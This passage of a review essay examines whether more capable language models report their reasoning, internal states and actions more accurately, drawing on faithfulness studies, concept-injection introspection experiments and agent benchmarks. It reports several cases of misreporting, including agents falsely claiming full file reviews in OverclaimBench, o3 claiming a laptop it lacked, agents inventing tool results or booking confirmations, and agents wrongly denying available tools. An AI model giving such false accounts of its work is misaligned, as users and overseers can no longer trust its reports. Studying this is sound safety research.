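| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |

Model size explains little of this. The two DeepSeek-R1 models scored almost the same, though one is more than twice as large as the other. Qwen3.5-122B and MiniMax-M2.5 each use 10 billion active parameters, yet necessity on film reviews was 0% for one and 37.1% for the other. Basu and Chakraborty argue that the best predictor is reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, which both o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 went through. They say writing a long trace isn't enough, citing Grok-4's reasoning mode as an example.

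The evidence that reinforcement learning makes explanations more faithful is weaker than it looks in the table. xAI has not said how it trained Grok-4's reasoning mode. Basu and Chakraborty classified it as lacking reinforcement learning because of how it behaved in their tests, so that behavior can't also be evidence that the training makes the difference. They group GPT-OSS-120B with the general-purpose models, but Young lists it as a product of reinforcement learning. This is a problem for them because its necessity on film reviews was close to zero. They also cite work by Han and colleagues in which reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers made models 10 to 14 points less faithful. The results support the claim that training matters, but not that reinforcement learning reliably helps.

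Low necessity is also hard to interpret. Given a film review that read "very, very slow", GPT-5.4 wrote five steps, nearly all of them versions of the claim that slowness is a fault. Removing any one left the others supporting the same verdict. Basu and Chakraborty call such reasoning decorative. It probably was unnecessary, but the slowness may well have been the real reason for the verdict, in which case the steps described that reason correctly.

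Their own experiments show that the result can depend on the task. In artificial reviews with conflicting signals, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story, necessity rose to between 28% and 35% for three models whose traces had seemed decorative. Asking for more careful explanations had much less effect. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to say why each step was necessary, it wrote more steps, but necessity rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

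### Why the studies disagree

GPT-OSS-120B had the second-highest rate of acknowledging hints in Young's study but one of the lowest necessity rates in Basu and Chakraborty's. Both results can be right, because Siegel and colleagues distinguish between explanatory faithfulness, where a text describes how the model decided, and causal faithfulness, where the answer depends on the text.

Suppose a model decides to reject a loan application as soon as it reads the applicant's income, then writes a trace that gives low income as the reason. The trace is correct, but deleting it would not change the decision. Now suppose another model reaches its decision by adding up the applicant's debts line by line, and needs every line to do so. The applicant's postcode also pushes it towards rejection, but the trace doesn't mention the postcode. Removing a line changes the answer, so the trace passes a test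 of necessity even though it omits part of the cause.

Greater capability can move these two properties in opposite directions. A stronger model can solve more problems without writing anything down, so its answers depend less on its trace, even if it describes its reasons better. Basu and Chakraborty's figures for mathematics fit this pattern, with necessity averaging 55% for a group of small models (up to 8 billion parameters) and 8.8% for GPT-5.4. The decline that Lanham and colleagues found is therefore not evidence that larger models give less accurate explanations.

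The range of model sizes tested also matters. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* starts with models of about 1 billion parameters and finds most of its improvement below 10 billion. Young's smallest model has 7 billion, and the proprietary models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* probably all have far more than 10 billion. If faithfulness rises steeply at first and then levels off, studies of large models will find little or no trend even though studies of small ones find a strong one. Siegel and colleagues found gains in every model family they tested, but plausible reasons are usually the real ones on the questions they used.

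The sceptics expect capability to help least with causes that nobody would guess, or that a model's training discourages it from admitting. There is little evidence on this. Siegel and colleagues' scores don't separate words that a reader would expect to matter, like "exultantly", from words that a reader wouldn't, like "greyish". Before training, the largest model in Hase and Potts's experiment was no better than the smallest at revealing planted cues. But the link between accuracy and acknowledgment in Young's data suggests that capability does help.

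Planted hints may also become less useful for studying the question. These tests need cases where the hint changed the answer, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* warns that such cases will disappear as models learn to ignore hints. The models Young tested still followed them. Qwen3.5-27B, which was among the more accurate half, switched to the hinted answer in 44.6% of trials, more often than any other model.

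## Do more capable models report their internal states more accurately?

Researchers can rarely list everything that led a model to a decision, so they can't fully check its explanation. A report of an internal state is easier to check, because they can create the state and then ask the model about it. In the best-known test of this kind, the two strongest Claude models did best, and in a test of small open models, the smallest did no better than chance. Between these extremes, accuracy doesn't rise steadily with capability, and it also depends heavily on post-training and the details of the test.

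### How concept injection works

Most of the evidence comes from concept injection, which adds the activation pattern for a known concept to a running model. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) likens it to neurosurgery. Lindsey devised the test in 2025 and tried it on nine Claude models. For the concept of bread, it works as follows:

1. Record the model's activations at one layer just before it answers the request "Tell me about bread". Subtract its average activations for the same request about other words. The difference, a list of numbers v, represents bread.
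2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network. Then ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
3. From just before the question until the end of the reply, add the pattern to the activations h at that layer, multiplied by a strength α, so that h′ = h + αv. The prompt stays the same, so the model can't find the answer by reading it.
4. Repeat the test without adding anything, to count false alarms.

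Another Claude model judged the replies. A reply succeeded only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the thought before using the concept's name. The last rule excludes replies in which the model only notices its own strange wording. In one failed trial, Claude denied detecting anything, wrote that its mental state felt like its "typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer to yes.

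### What Lindsey found in nine Claude models

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. None of the released models reported an injection in 100 trials without one, though that result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Claude often missed weak injections, and very strong ones made its replies incoherent. Sometimes it denied detecting a thought but mentioned the injected concept anyway. After an injection of "ocean", it replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

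Lindsey checked two simpler explanations for Opus 4.1's reports of injected concepts. An injection might make the model more likely to say yes to anything, so he injected concepts while asking unrelated questions to which it normally answered no. It did not say yes more often. An injection might also make the model more likely to talk about the injected concept, such as bread, and claiming to detect a thought about bread would be one way to do so. He changed the prompt to let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

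The two Opus models performed best, but among the other seven, success did not strongly correlate with capability. The evidence for a trend therefore comes from those two models. Lindsey also used the layer and strength that worked best for each model, so the 20% figure applies to favourable conditions.

Post-training complicates the comparison further. Lindsey tested several base models, which have been trained only to predict text. They often reported injections that hadn't happened, and none had more correct detections than false alarms. He also tested unreleased "helpful-only" versions of the Claude models, which have the same base as the released versions but different post-training, meant to prevent refusals. Some of these gave many false alarms. But the helpful-only versions of some older models did better than the released ones, which were reluctant to take part in such exercises.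 A low score can therefore reflect unwillingness to answer instead of poor access to internal states.

His other experiments give mixed evidence on whether capability helps. In one, he injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to name the word it was thinking of or to repeat the sentence. All nine models did well above chance on both tasks, and the two Opus models did best. They also did best in the experiment described earlier, in which an injected concept could lead Claude to accept a word placed in its reply as its own. But that effect was strongest when the concept was injected just over halfway through Opus 4.1's layers, while the other two tests worked best about two thirds of the way through. Lindsey concludes that different kinds of introspection probably use different mechanisms, so a model that improves at one may not improve at another.

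The last experiment tested whether models could control an internal state, rather than report on one. Lindsey asked models to copy a sentence while thinking about something, such as aquariums, or while not thinking about it. All the models represented aquariums more strongly when told to think about them than when told not to, and the difference was typically larger in the older, less capable models. In newer models such as Opus 4.1, this representation faded by the final layer, so it no longer affected the choice of words, while in older models it persisted through the final layer.

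### Whether larger open models do better

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) compares six small open models, three Llama and three Gemma. It first shows that Lindsey's yes-or-no question can mislead when the model is small. In Llama 3.1 8B, a shift towards "Yes" was not evidence that the model had detected an injected thought, because injections raised the score of "Yes" relative to "No" just as much for questions such as "Is the Moon made of green cheese?" as for questions about the injected thought. Across 40 combinations of layer and injection strength, the two increases had a correlation of 0.999.

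Hahami and colleagues therefore used two tasks in which a bias towards answering yes can't help: identifying which of several numbered sentences contained the injection, and identifying which of two sentences received the stronger injection. At the best settings, the Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters identified the right sentence out of five at most 20%, about 65% and about 88% of the time, respectively. For abstract concepts, the Gemma models with about 2, 4 and 26 billion parameters identified the stronger injection about 85%, 90% and 95% of the time. Performance generally improved with size, though not at every step on every task.

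The skill is narrow, though this isn't clear from the scores at the best settings. The table shows the Llama models' scores when choosing among ten sentences, where guessing would score 10%.

| Sentences correctly located | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best setting, before training | 15.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of all settings, before training | 9.6% | 14.4% | 16.8% |
| Average of all settings, after training | 60.6% | 34.7% | 28.3% |

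The two larger models found the sentence every time at some combination of layer and strength, but did little better than guessing on average across all combinations. All three models averaged below the 50% expected from guessing when they had to compare two strengths.

Training on examples of injections then reversed the order, and the smallest model ended with the highest average. This is the opposite of what Hase and Potts found when they trained models to admit the influence of cues. The reversal may partly reflect the researchers' use of the same injection strengths for every model, because a given strength disturbs a model more when its activations are smaller. The result still shows that a model with 1 billion parameters has enough capacity for the task, so size alone doesn't explain its failure before training.

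### Having information and reporting it

Comparing one model with itself at different stages of training avoids many of these problems, because its size and design stay the same while its general ability grows. Rubin and colleagues did this with OLMo 3 32B, whose developers have released copies from throughout its training. In the experiment described earlier, the model and a simple classifier each had to identify which of nine sentences had been disturbed. The disturbance was four times the size of a typical activation.

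| Stage of training | Layer disturbed | Classifier | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Finished base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

The model had the information early in training but learned to report it only later. This is some of the clearest evidence that self-reports improve as a model becomes more capable. Rubin and colleagues also cite a study of OLMo models by Fornasiere and colleagues, who disturbed the models with random noise and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen activations. There too, the ability to locate a disturbance emerged during basic training.

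The first row of the table exaggerates the gap between having and reporting information. The classifier learned from 288 labelled examples, while the model was given none. A model that has barely begun training may also fail because it doesn't understand the question. The last row is better evidence of the gap, because the finished base model answered well when the disturbance was at layer 0. With the disturbance at layer 6, the classifier still found the right sentence 83.1% of the time, but the model found it less than half as often. Anyone who had tested only layer 6 would have concluded that the model was poor at this kind of report.

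Rubin and colleagues also caution that when the answer is easy to recover from a model's internal states, the model can learn to report it without any general ability to inspect its own computation. In the networks with random weights mentioned earlier, a classifier could still identify the disturbed sentence 21.5% of the time 256 tokens after the list, about twice the rate expected by chance.

Saying whether a disturbance occurred seems to require more than locating it. Rubin and colleagues cite Macar and colleagues, who found that yes-or-no detection emerges during preference optimisation, the part of post-training that teaches a model which of two responses people prefer. This fits Lindsey's finding that base models raise too many false alarms. A model only has to choose the most unusual sentence to locate a disturbance, but to say whether one occurred at all, it needs a threshold for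 what counts as unusual and a habit of saying no below it. Post-training may teach both without improving the model's access to its activations.

Post-training may also teach a model not to report what it detects. In the experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B denied injections in its replies, although the signal in its middle layers clearly favoured "yes" before weakening in the last few layers. The model reported 39.9% of injections with the informative prompt described earlier, but only 0.3% without it. The prompt did not make the model more intelligent, so researchers who compare models using a single prompt can mistake a difference in how readily they report injections for a difference in their ability to detect them.

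### Noticing an injection without knowing what it is

The largest open models can also detect injections, but they are poor at identifying what was injected. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's main test on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of trials and Llama in 4.3% to 31.7%. There were no false alarms in the control trials, 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama. But Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time and Llama at most 12.9%. These figures exclude incoherent replies, so they aren't directly comparable with Claude's 20%.

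When the models named the wrong concept, they most often said "apple" (74.8% of the time for Qwen and 21.3% for Llama). Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the researchers had injected. If the models could partly detect the content of an injection, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "cake" for "bread".

Lederman and Mahowald then showed that noticing an injected concept and naming it can vary separately. Before the test question, the model normally acknowledges the instructions with "Ok". When they replaced this with the concept itself, such as "Bread", correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen, while detection rose by at most 11.4. When they stopped the injection just before Qwen replied, it reported an injection almost as often but was much less likely to mention the concept, at least for injections in the later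 layers. The timing of guesses also supported this distinction, since wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into a reply and correct ones after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. The models name the concept correctly when the injection has pushed their choice of words towards it for long enough. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain themselves.

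The same explanation could apply to some of Claude's successes. Lindsey required Claude to report a thought before naming it, but this doesn't show that the name came from the same internal recognition. When he injected random patterns, which correspond to no known concept, Opus 4.1 noticed 9 out of 100. Claude's words for patterns without a clear meaning included "mirror" and "Pennsylvania". Lindsey suspects that Claude made these words up, though it may still have detected the injections. The helpful-only version of Opus 4 named "apple" and "elephant" most often in its false alarms.

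Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed the injection before asking their question, so it was no longer pushing the model's words towards the concept. The model's answers still carried information about which of nine concepts they had injected, 0.61 bits with an ordinary prompt and 1.05 bits with the informative one. Perfect identification would carry log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. Lederman and Mahowald reply that traces of a concept can persist in the stored activations and make its name more likely without the model recognising it as an injected thought. Neither experiment settles whether the model recognises the injected thought, because recognition and lingering traces would both make the right name more likely.

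Counting how often a model reports an injection can overstate its self-knowledge, so tests also need a controlled measure of whether it names the right concept. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), which tested models that process images as well as text, Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of concept injections, 9% of random ones, and none when nothing had been injected. But it named the right concept in only 3.3% of trials, compared with 8.7% under a control prompt that tested only the injection's effect on its words. Among the models that could follow the control prompt, only Gemma 3 27B named the concept more often when asked about its thoughts.

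These results also give little support to the idea that detection simply improves with model size. Llama 3.1 405B has more parameters than Qwen3-235B but had a lower peak detection rate. The forum post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on llama 3 1 405b* reports no success with the same Llama model under a stricter rule, which required it to detect and identify the concept together. Lederman and Mahowald had asked their AI grader to judge names leniently, so whether the largest Llama model can identify an injection may depend partly on the scoring.

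A model can also say yes without detecting an injection. When Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen whether another model had received an injection, at many layers it said yes as often as when they asked about Qwen itself. Even at one of the settings where Qwen distinguished itself from other models, it agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At such settings it said yes more often when asked about its own injected thoughts, so the effect didn't disappear, but a good part of the raw detection rate may be agreement with whatever the prompt suggests.

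### Whether detecting an anomaly is self-observation

Singh and colleagues accept that concept injection tests something internal, but dispute that success shows introspection, which they say requires both privileged access and second-order computation. For the second, a model must represent a fact about itself, such as "my normal processing has been disturbed", and not merely react to the disturbance.

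Some well-known tests don't require privileged access, because a model can work out the answer from the input alone. Ji-An and colleagues had models read sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" and sorted the resulting activations into two groups. After seeing examples labelled by group, a model had to predict the group for a new sentence. It could do this without knowing its own activations, because the groups largely followed the meaning of the sentences, such as whether the speaker had done something wrong. When Singh and colleagues defined the groups by a pattern unrelated to meaning, Llama 3.1 8B did little better than always choosing the larger group, and Llama 3.1 70B gave similar results.

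In another test, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, models had to report how strongly they held a belief, such as that the capital of France is Paris, after reading text that said it was Rome. A simple classifier given only the initial representations of the words "France" and "Rome" predicted the right category at least as well as the models did. In both tests, a more capable model could score higher just by understanding the text better, which would look like better introspection.

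Concept injection meets the first condition, because the prompt is the same with and without the injection, but the second is harder to meet. In Lindsey's trials, "someone has changed my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are always true together, so a model that can detect only that its state is unusual will still seem to detect the change to its activations. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which a strange prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any injection. Four open models often reported injections in these trials, even when instructed to distinguish injections from the effects of a strange prompt.

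This is a serious problem for reliability, however one defines introspection, because a model that mistakes a strange prompt for tampering gives a false account of its own state. Lindsey's experiment with the unrelated sentence partly addresses the problem, since Claude could name the injected word and still copy the sentence correctly. This shows that Claude could tell the text from the injection when prompted for each in turn, but not that it would recognise a prompt designed to imitate an injection.

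Passing this harder test still wouldn't satisfy Singh and colleagues. They describe a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an activation exceeds a limit. The rule could detect injections reliably, but it has no representation of its own states as states. They think that showing a model has such a representation would take evidence about its internal organisation as well as its behaviour. Part of the dispute is about the word "introspection", which Lindsey defines by what a model can do, and they acknowledge that he doesn't claim the stronger kind. The simple rule would be good enough for someone who only wants accurate reports, but it would only report altered activations. If a model detected injections this way, a higher score wouldn't be evidence that it can explain why it refused a loan.

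### Why outsiders can't test the strongest models

To inject a concept, a researcher has to change the model's activations while it runs. Anyone can do this with an open model, but companies usually offer their strongest models through services that exchange only text or other content. Singh and colleagues note that they couldn't repeat Lindsey's experiment directly because nobody outside Anthropic has this access to the models he tested. Lindsey ran his experiments before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they don't cover later Claude models.

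In the review *LLM Introspection*, published on 4 December, Shiller (2026) reran existing injection experiments on a wide range of models and tested whether the results could be explained without introspection. He describes his findings as "fairly messy" and argues that other factors can account for much of what looks like introspection. He also examined how accurate answers relate to models' tendency to deny having mental states because they identify as AI. He considers the strongest models the most plausible candidates for introspection, but only researchers inside the leading companies can test them directly. Since he can explain similar results in open models without introspection, he thinks those researchers now have to show that their models are different.

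That is a reasonable demand, but his results can't refute the view that introspection grows with capability. If introspection appears only in the strongest models, weaker ones should fail in the ways he describes. The evidence for that view is also limited. Quanta Magazine reports that the models Lindsey tested could "at least sometimes" detect and describe injections, but this result comes from Anthropic testing its own models. Anthropic could make it much more informative by running the newer controls on Claude, such as prompts that imitate injections and questions about whether another model has received one.

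### From a planted signal to an ordinary reason

An injection is a strong pattern that doesn't match the surrounding text. A model that turns down a loan because of the applicant's postcode has no such mismatch to detect. The postcode is in the application, and if the model always treats postcodes this way, their influence is part of its normal processing. A mechanism that detects unusual activity could improve until it detected every injection and still not reveal this bias.

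Even with injections, models perform worse when they don't know what to look for. Lindsey injected concepts into Opus 4.1 and asked only, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" The injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the concept, such as one that described different textures of remembering after an injection of "memories". Someone who asks a model why it made a decision usually can't tell it which influence to look for.

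Reports may also fail for the internal states people most want to know about. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found that language models do not report injected pain states. It also cites Martorell and Bianchi, who showed that asking a model to rate its internal state displaces that state. Training may not easily solve the problem, since Rivera and Africa, cited in the same paper, found that a model trained to detect injected concepts could detect new ones only if their activation patterns were close to those it had trained on.

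A model's learned preferences are closer to the causes of its ordinary decisions than an injected word is. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) gave Qwen3 models random preferences like those in the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, with no training in self-report. Models of every size, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, learned to choose according to these preferences about equally well, but only the largest showed signs of learning to report them. But the 14-billion-parameter model reported its preferences markedly better when training changed only the first 10 to 20 of its 40 layers. The researchers suggest that this stored the preferences early enough in the network for the layers that produce the report to use them.

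## Do more capable agents report their actions and tool use more accurately?

An agent can usually check a report of its actions against its transcript, without observing its own activations, so if greater capability makes any kind of self-report accurate, it should be this kind. More capable agents tend to mislead users less often overall, mainly because they leave less work undone. When they do leave work undone, there is little evidence that they are more likely than less capable agents to say so, except when something in the record clearly marks the failure.

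### The laptop that o3 didn't have

In April 2025, Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues at the research laboratory Transluce published *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-release o3 Model*, which describes tests of an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that had no tool for running code. The model often claimed to have run code anyway, and in 71 transcripts it claimed to have used a laptop. It could have avoided the error by checking the conversation, which contained no such tool call.

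OpenAI built the released o3 to use Python and other tools, which weren't available in this test, so the model may have described what it would normally have done. It may also have been imitating how people describe their work, since a person with a laptop could truthfully make such a claim. Chowdhury and colleagues pointed out that o3 couldn't reread its private reasoning from earlier turns, which might lead it to invent an account when a user asked how it had reached an answer. That doesn't explain why o3 mentioned a laptop, because its earlier reasoning couldn't have involved using one.

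According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI said o3 made false claims because graders, the systems that scored its attempts during training, had rewarded attempts that merely looked successful. To fix this, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure.

### How OverclaimBench checks a report against the record

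Smyth and colleagues tested whether newer agents report their work accurately when the task is possible but tedious. Their test, OverclaimBench, has five tasks, each of which asks an agent to review a collection of files and write a one-page brief:

- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
- a review of an infrastructure configuration (100 files)
- a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files)
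- a plan for a software team's next few weeks of work (519 documents)
- a check of a collection of mathematical proofs (240 files)

The prompts asked agents to say how they had scoped their review, and did not pressure them to lie. Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own command-line programs, and four open models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three tasks involving code. This left 1,140 runs. Each proprietary model could read all the files for any task at once, and the largest set of files took up 76% of the smallest model limit.

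To measure coverage, the researchers identified lines that appear in only one file. They counted a file as "touched" if a tool result included at least one of its unique lines, whether the main agent or a helper agent made the call. A long file can therefore count as touched when an agent has seen only one line of it, though seeing just the file's name doesn't count.

Claude Opus 4.8 then compared each incomplete review with the list of untouched files. It classed reports that disclosed the gap as admissions, reports that didn't mention it as omissions, and reports that falsely claimed full coverage as explicit overclaims. Smyth and colleagues call omissions and overclaims misleading. They had Claude judge every incomplete run eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the runs. Most disagreements were over whether a misleading report was an omission or an overclaim.

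Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of the reports on those runs were misleading. In the most extreme published example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full. Claude Opus 5 claimed to have read all 221 files of the payments service, "not a sample", though it hadn't opened 46 of them. More subtly, GPT-5.6-terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled" all 221 files but didn't mention that it had never opened 85 of them.

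### Two error rates for the same agents

An agent can mislead less often by finishing more reviews or by being more honest about the ones it doesn't finish. The table separates the two, using run counts from Smyth and colleagues.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Misleading, all runs | Misleading, incomplete runs | False claim of full review, incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 62% | 83% | 64% |
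| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 36% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 40% | 75% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 75% | 96% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 74% | 90% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 56% | 95% | 58% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 62% | 76% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 85% | 85% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 39% | 65% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 40% | 67% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 57% | 85% | 63% |
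| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 47% | 82% | 74% |

Claude Sonnet 5 misled the user in 62% of all runs and the more capable Claude Fable 5 in 40%. Each figure is the share of incomplete reviews multiplied by the share of those that were misleading:

Sonnet 5: 0.75 × 0.83 = 0.62

Fable 5: 0.53 × 0.75 = 0.40

If Fable had misled users about incomplete reviews as often as Sonnet did, it would still have misled them in only 44% of all runs, so about 18 points of the 22-point drop in misleading reports come from finishing more reviews. Fable falsely claimed a full review in 74% of its incomplete runs, compared with 64% of Sonnet's, because when it didn't mention a gap, it almost always claimed full coverage. With only 75 incomplete runs for Sonnet and 53 for Fable, chance could explain both Fable's higher rate of false claims and its slightly lower rate of misleading reports among incomplete runs.

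Fable's reports are still more useful to someone who has to decide whether to believe them. Each model produced 87 reports that admitted no gap in the review. Sonnet had touched every file in 25 of those cases, and Fable had in 47. But a user who relies on the agent to disclose an unfinished review has no good evidence that Fable is the safer choice.

Opus 5 was the most honest of the twelve models about incomplete reviews, though Anthropic's *Opus 5 System Card* (2026) states that it is not more capable overall than Fable 5. Across companies, more capable models don't consistently even finish the work more often. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, touched every file slightly more often than Opus 5.

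Smyth and colleagues tested the effect of capability in a separate experiment with three Claude and three GPT models. Over 1,200 runs, they either required the agents to hand part of the work to helper agents or forbade it. They found no effect of capability in either family on how often the reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. The experiment could have missed a modest effect because it included only three models per family and some conditions had few incomplete reviews.

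The two error rates again moved in opposite directions. Requiring helpers raised the share of complete reviews from 43% to 67.5%, so misleading reports fell from 46% to 30.5% of all runs. Among incomplete reviews, however, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The reviews that remained incomplete may have been harder to report correctly. The main agent also receives only what its helpers send back, which may not show that one of them skipped a file. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on helpers' claims without checking them.

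A small change in wording may have mattered more than the choice of model. Opus 5 completed 39 of its 100 reviews in the main test and 72 of 100 when the researchers forbade helpers, although it used no helpers in either case. The added instruction told it to do all the work itself, which may have acted as a reminder to read everything.

### What the false claims concealed

The researchers planted one to four defects in each collection of files, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of these defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more (76.8%), but their users knew the review was incomplete.

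Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. So the misses came from not reading rather than from the false claim, but the claim removed the user's reason to look again.

These rates don't describe agents' work in general. The researchers used only five tasks, which they developed mainly by testing versions on Claude Opus, and this may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. They also made the collections large and spread out the evidence, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. But their scoring is lenient. When GPT-5.6-sol touched all 240 proofs but read only 57% of the lines, its claim to have read them all counted as accurate. Among runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines, so a stricter test would probably find more false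 claims.

### When a tool returns nothing useful

An agent can also call a tool correctly and get back a result it can't use. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) created this situation in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* by making models call a tool to look up something like a bank balance. Some calls returned an error or a timeout, while others were marked successful but returned a blacked-out, garbled, outdated or missing value.

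The researchers counted a response as dishonest if it gave a value without a warning or blamed a restriction that didn't exist. When instructed to rely on the tool's value, Gemini 2.5 Flash responded dishonestly to 14.1% of the 688 questions the tools were supposed to be able to answer. Across the instructions tested, including those that ship with popular agent software, the rate ranged from about 10% to 25%.

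Almost all of this depended on whether the result showed that the tool had failed. With the same instructions to rely on the tool, the model was never dishonest about an error or a timeout, but it was dishonest in 45.3% of cases when the tool reported success and returned a blacked-out value. "Dishonest" is a strong word for some of these responses, since a model that gives garbled characters as the account balance may not have noticed that they aren't a balance. But models expressed doubt about the values they passed on in only one of 5,111 responses.

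Adding one instruction cut the rate of dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.87%. The instruction listed the kinds of result that count as failures and required the model to begin its answer with a line stating whether the tool had returned a usable value. Instructions to check the result that gave no set way to declare a failure only reduced the rate to between 4.5% and 6.5%. Adding the same instruction to three sets of instructions from existing agent software cut dishonest responses by a factor of two to five.

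But every tool call in the test failed, so a model that always reported a failure would have looked perfectly honest. The study therefore doesn't show how often the instruction would make a model reject a good result.

This study partly supports the capability view. Sethi and colleagues found the same pattern in three other models, with higher rates of dishonesty in the smaller ones, and they suggest that capability sets the base rate. That makes sense when the problem is recognising a bad result, because a model that reads better should recognise more of them. But the main results come from a single model, released in 2025, and the comparison covers only four models from two companies.

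*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea, describes an agent that built on an unverified result while booking flights through a web browser. After the agent clicked "Pay", the tool returned an instruction to take a snapshot to see what had changed. The agent waited instead, then claimed to see a message that the payment had gone through. The next snapshot still showed the payment form. The agent clicked again, claimed to see the reservation details, added two flights to a calendar and told the user that the booking was complete.

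In that case the agent lacked the information it needed and didn't look for it. In another case, an agent had the information it needed but still made a false claim. It had to send a new employee a welcome email with the staff handbook attached, and it noted in its reasoning that it couldn't read the file and wouldn't be able to attach it. Two steps later, it sent an email saying the handbook was attached. Baek and colleagues don't name the three models they tested, so we can't tell from these cases whether stronger agents make such mistakes less often.

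### False reports in everyday use

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, and kept 16,118. In 22.58% of these, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by claiming that a test or upload had succeeded when the developer's next message showed it hadn't.

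Some of these false reports are wrong about results rather than actions. An agent that writes a feature and wrongly says it works may have described its actions correctly. Checking the transcript would expose that error only if the agent had also run a test. False reports and faulty code occurred in the same sessions somewhat more often than expected by chance, which is what we would see if many of these reports were mistaken claims of success.

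From February 2025 to April 2026, developers' objections became less frequent per message, but false reports made up a growing share of them. False reports may still have become less common, but declined more slowly than other faults. The growth in their share was not statistically significant when Tang and colleagues analyzed agents in code editors and command-line programs separately. Some of it may have come from the growing number of command-line sessions, where false reports make up 26.7% of episodes, compared with 20.4% in editors.

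Most of the records don't identify the model, so the study can't directly link false reports to capability. It also misses every false report that the developer didn't notice or didn't mention. If newer agents' false reports are harder to detect, the records would make those agents look more honest than they are.

Complaints on the forum site Reddit have the same limitation. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 posts for *Babysitting AI Agents* and found 6,623 descriptions of agents carrying out tasks in ways their users hadn't expected. Agents misreported their actions in 10.3% of these. One user described an agent that claimed to have updated 15 files when it had left one unchanged. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the share of complaints about agents ignoring instructions or plans fell, and the share about wasted time and money rose. The researchers found no significant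 trend in misreporting, which is weak evidence against rapid improvement.

### Which tools an agent thinks it has

Another 3.1% of the complaints that Mittal and colleagues found were about agents misstating their tools or abilities. Unlike o3, which falsely claimed to have a laptop, these agents sometimes denied having tools that were available to them. One told its user it couldn't send email, although the user had connected it to a Gmail account. Tang and colleagues describe agents that declined to take a screenshot despite having a browser tool that could do it, and others that refused to call an available model because their knowledge was out of date. The Replit agent made a similar mistake when it said a rollback was impossible.

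An agent's prompt normally lists its tools, so the agent could correct these errors by reading it. But an agent that relies instead on its training text, which mostly describes older systems, will tend to underestimate what it can do. An agent that was trained with tools may overestimate its abilities when those tools are missing, as o3 perhaps did.

When the prompt describes a single tool clearly, such denials seem to be rare. In Sethi and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a false reason for refusing in at most 1.74% of cases. That figure excludes 336 questions that asked for something the tool couldn't provide, because the AI judge had been marking truthful refusals as false. None of these studies compares stronger and weaker models on claims about tools, so it is unclear whether more capable models make more accurate claims.

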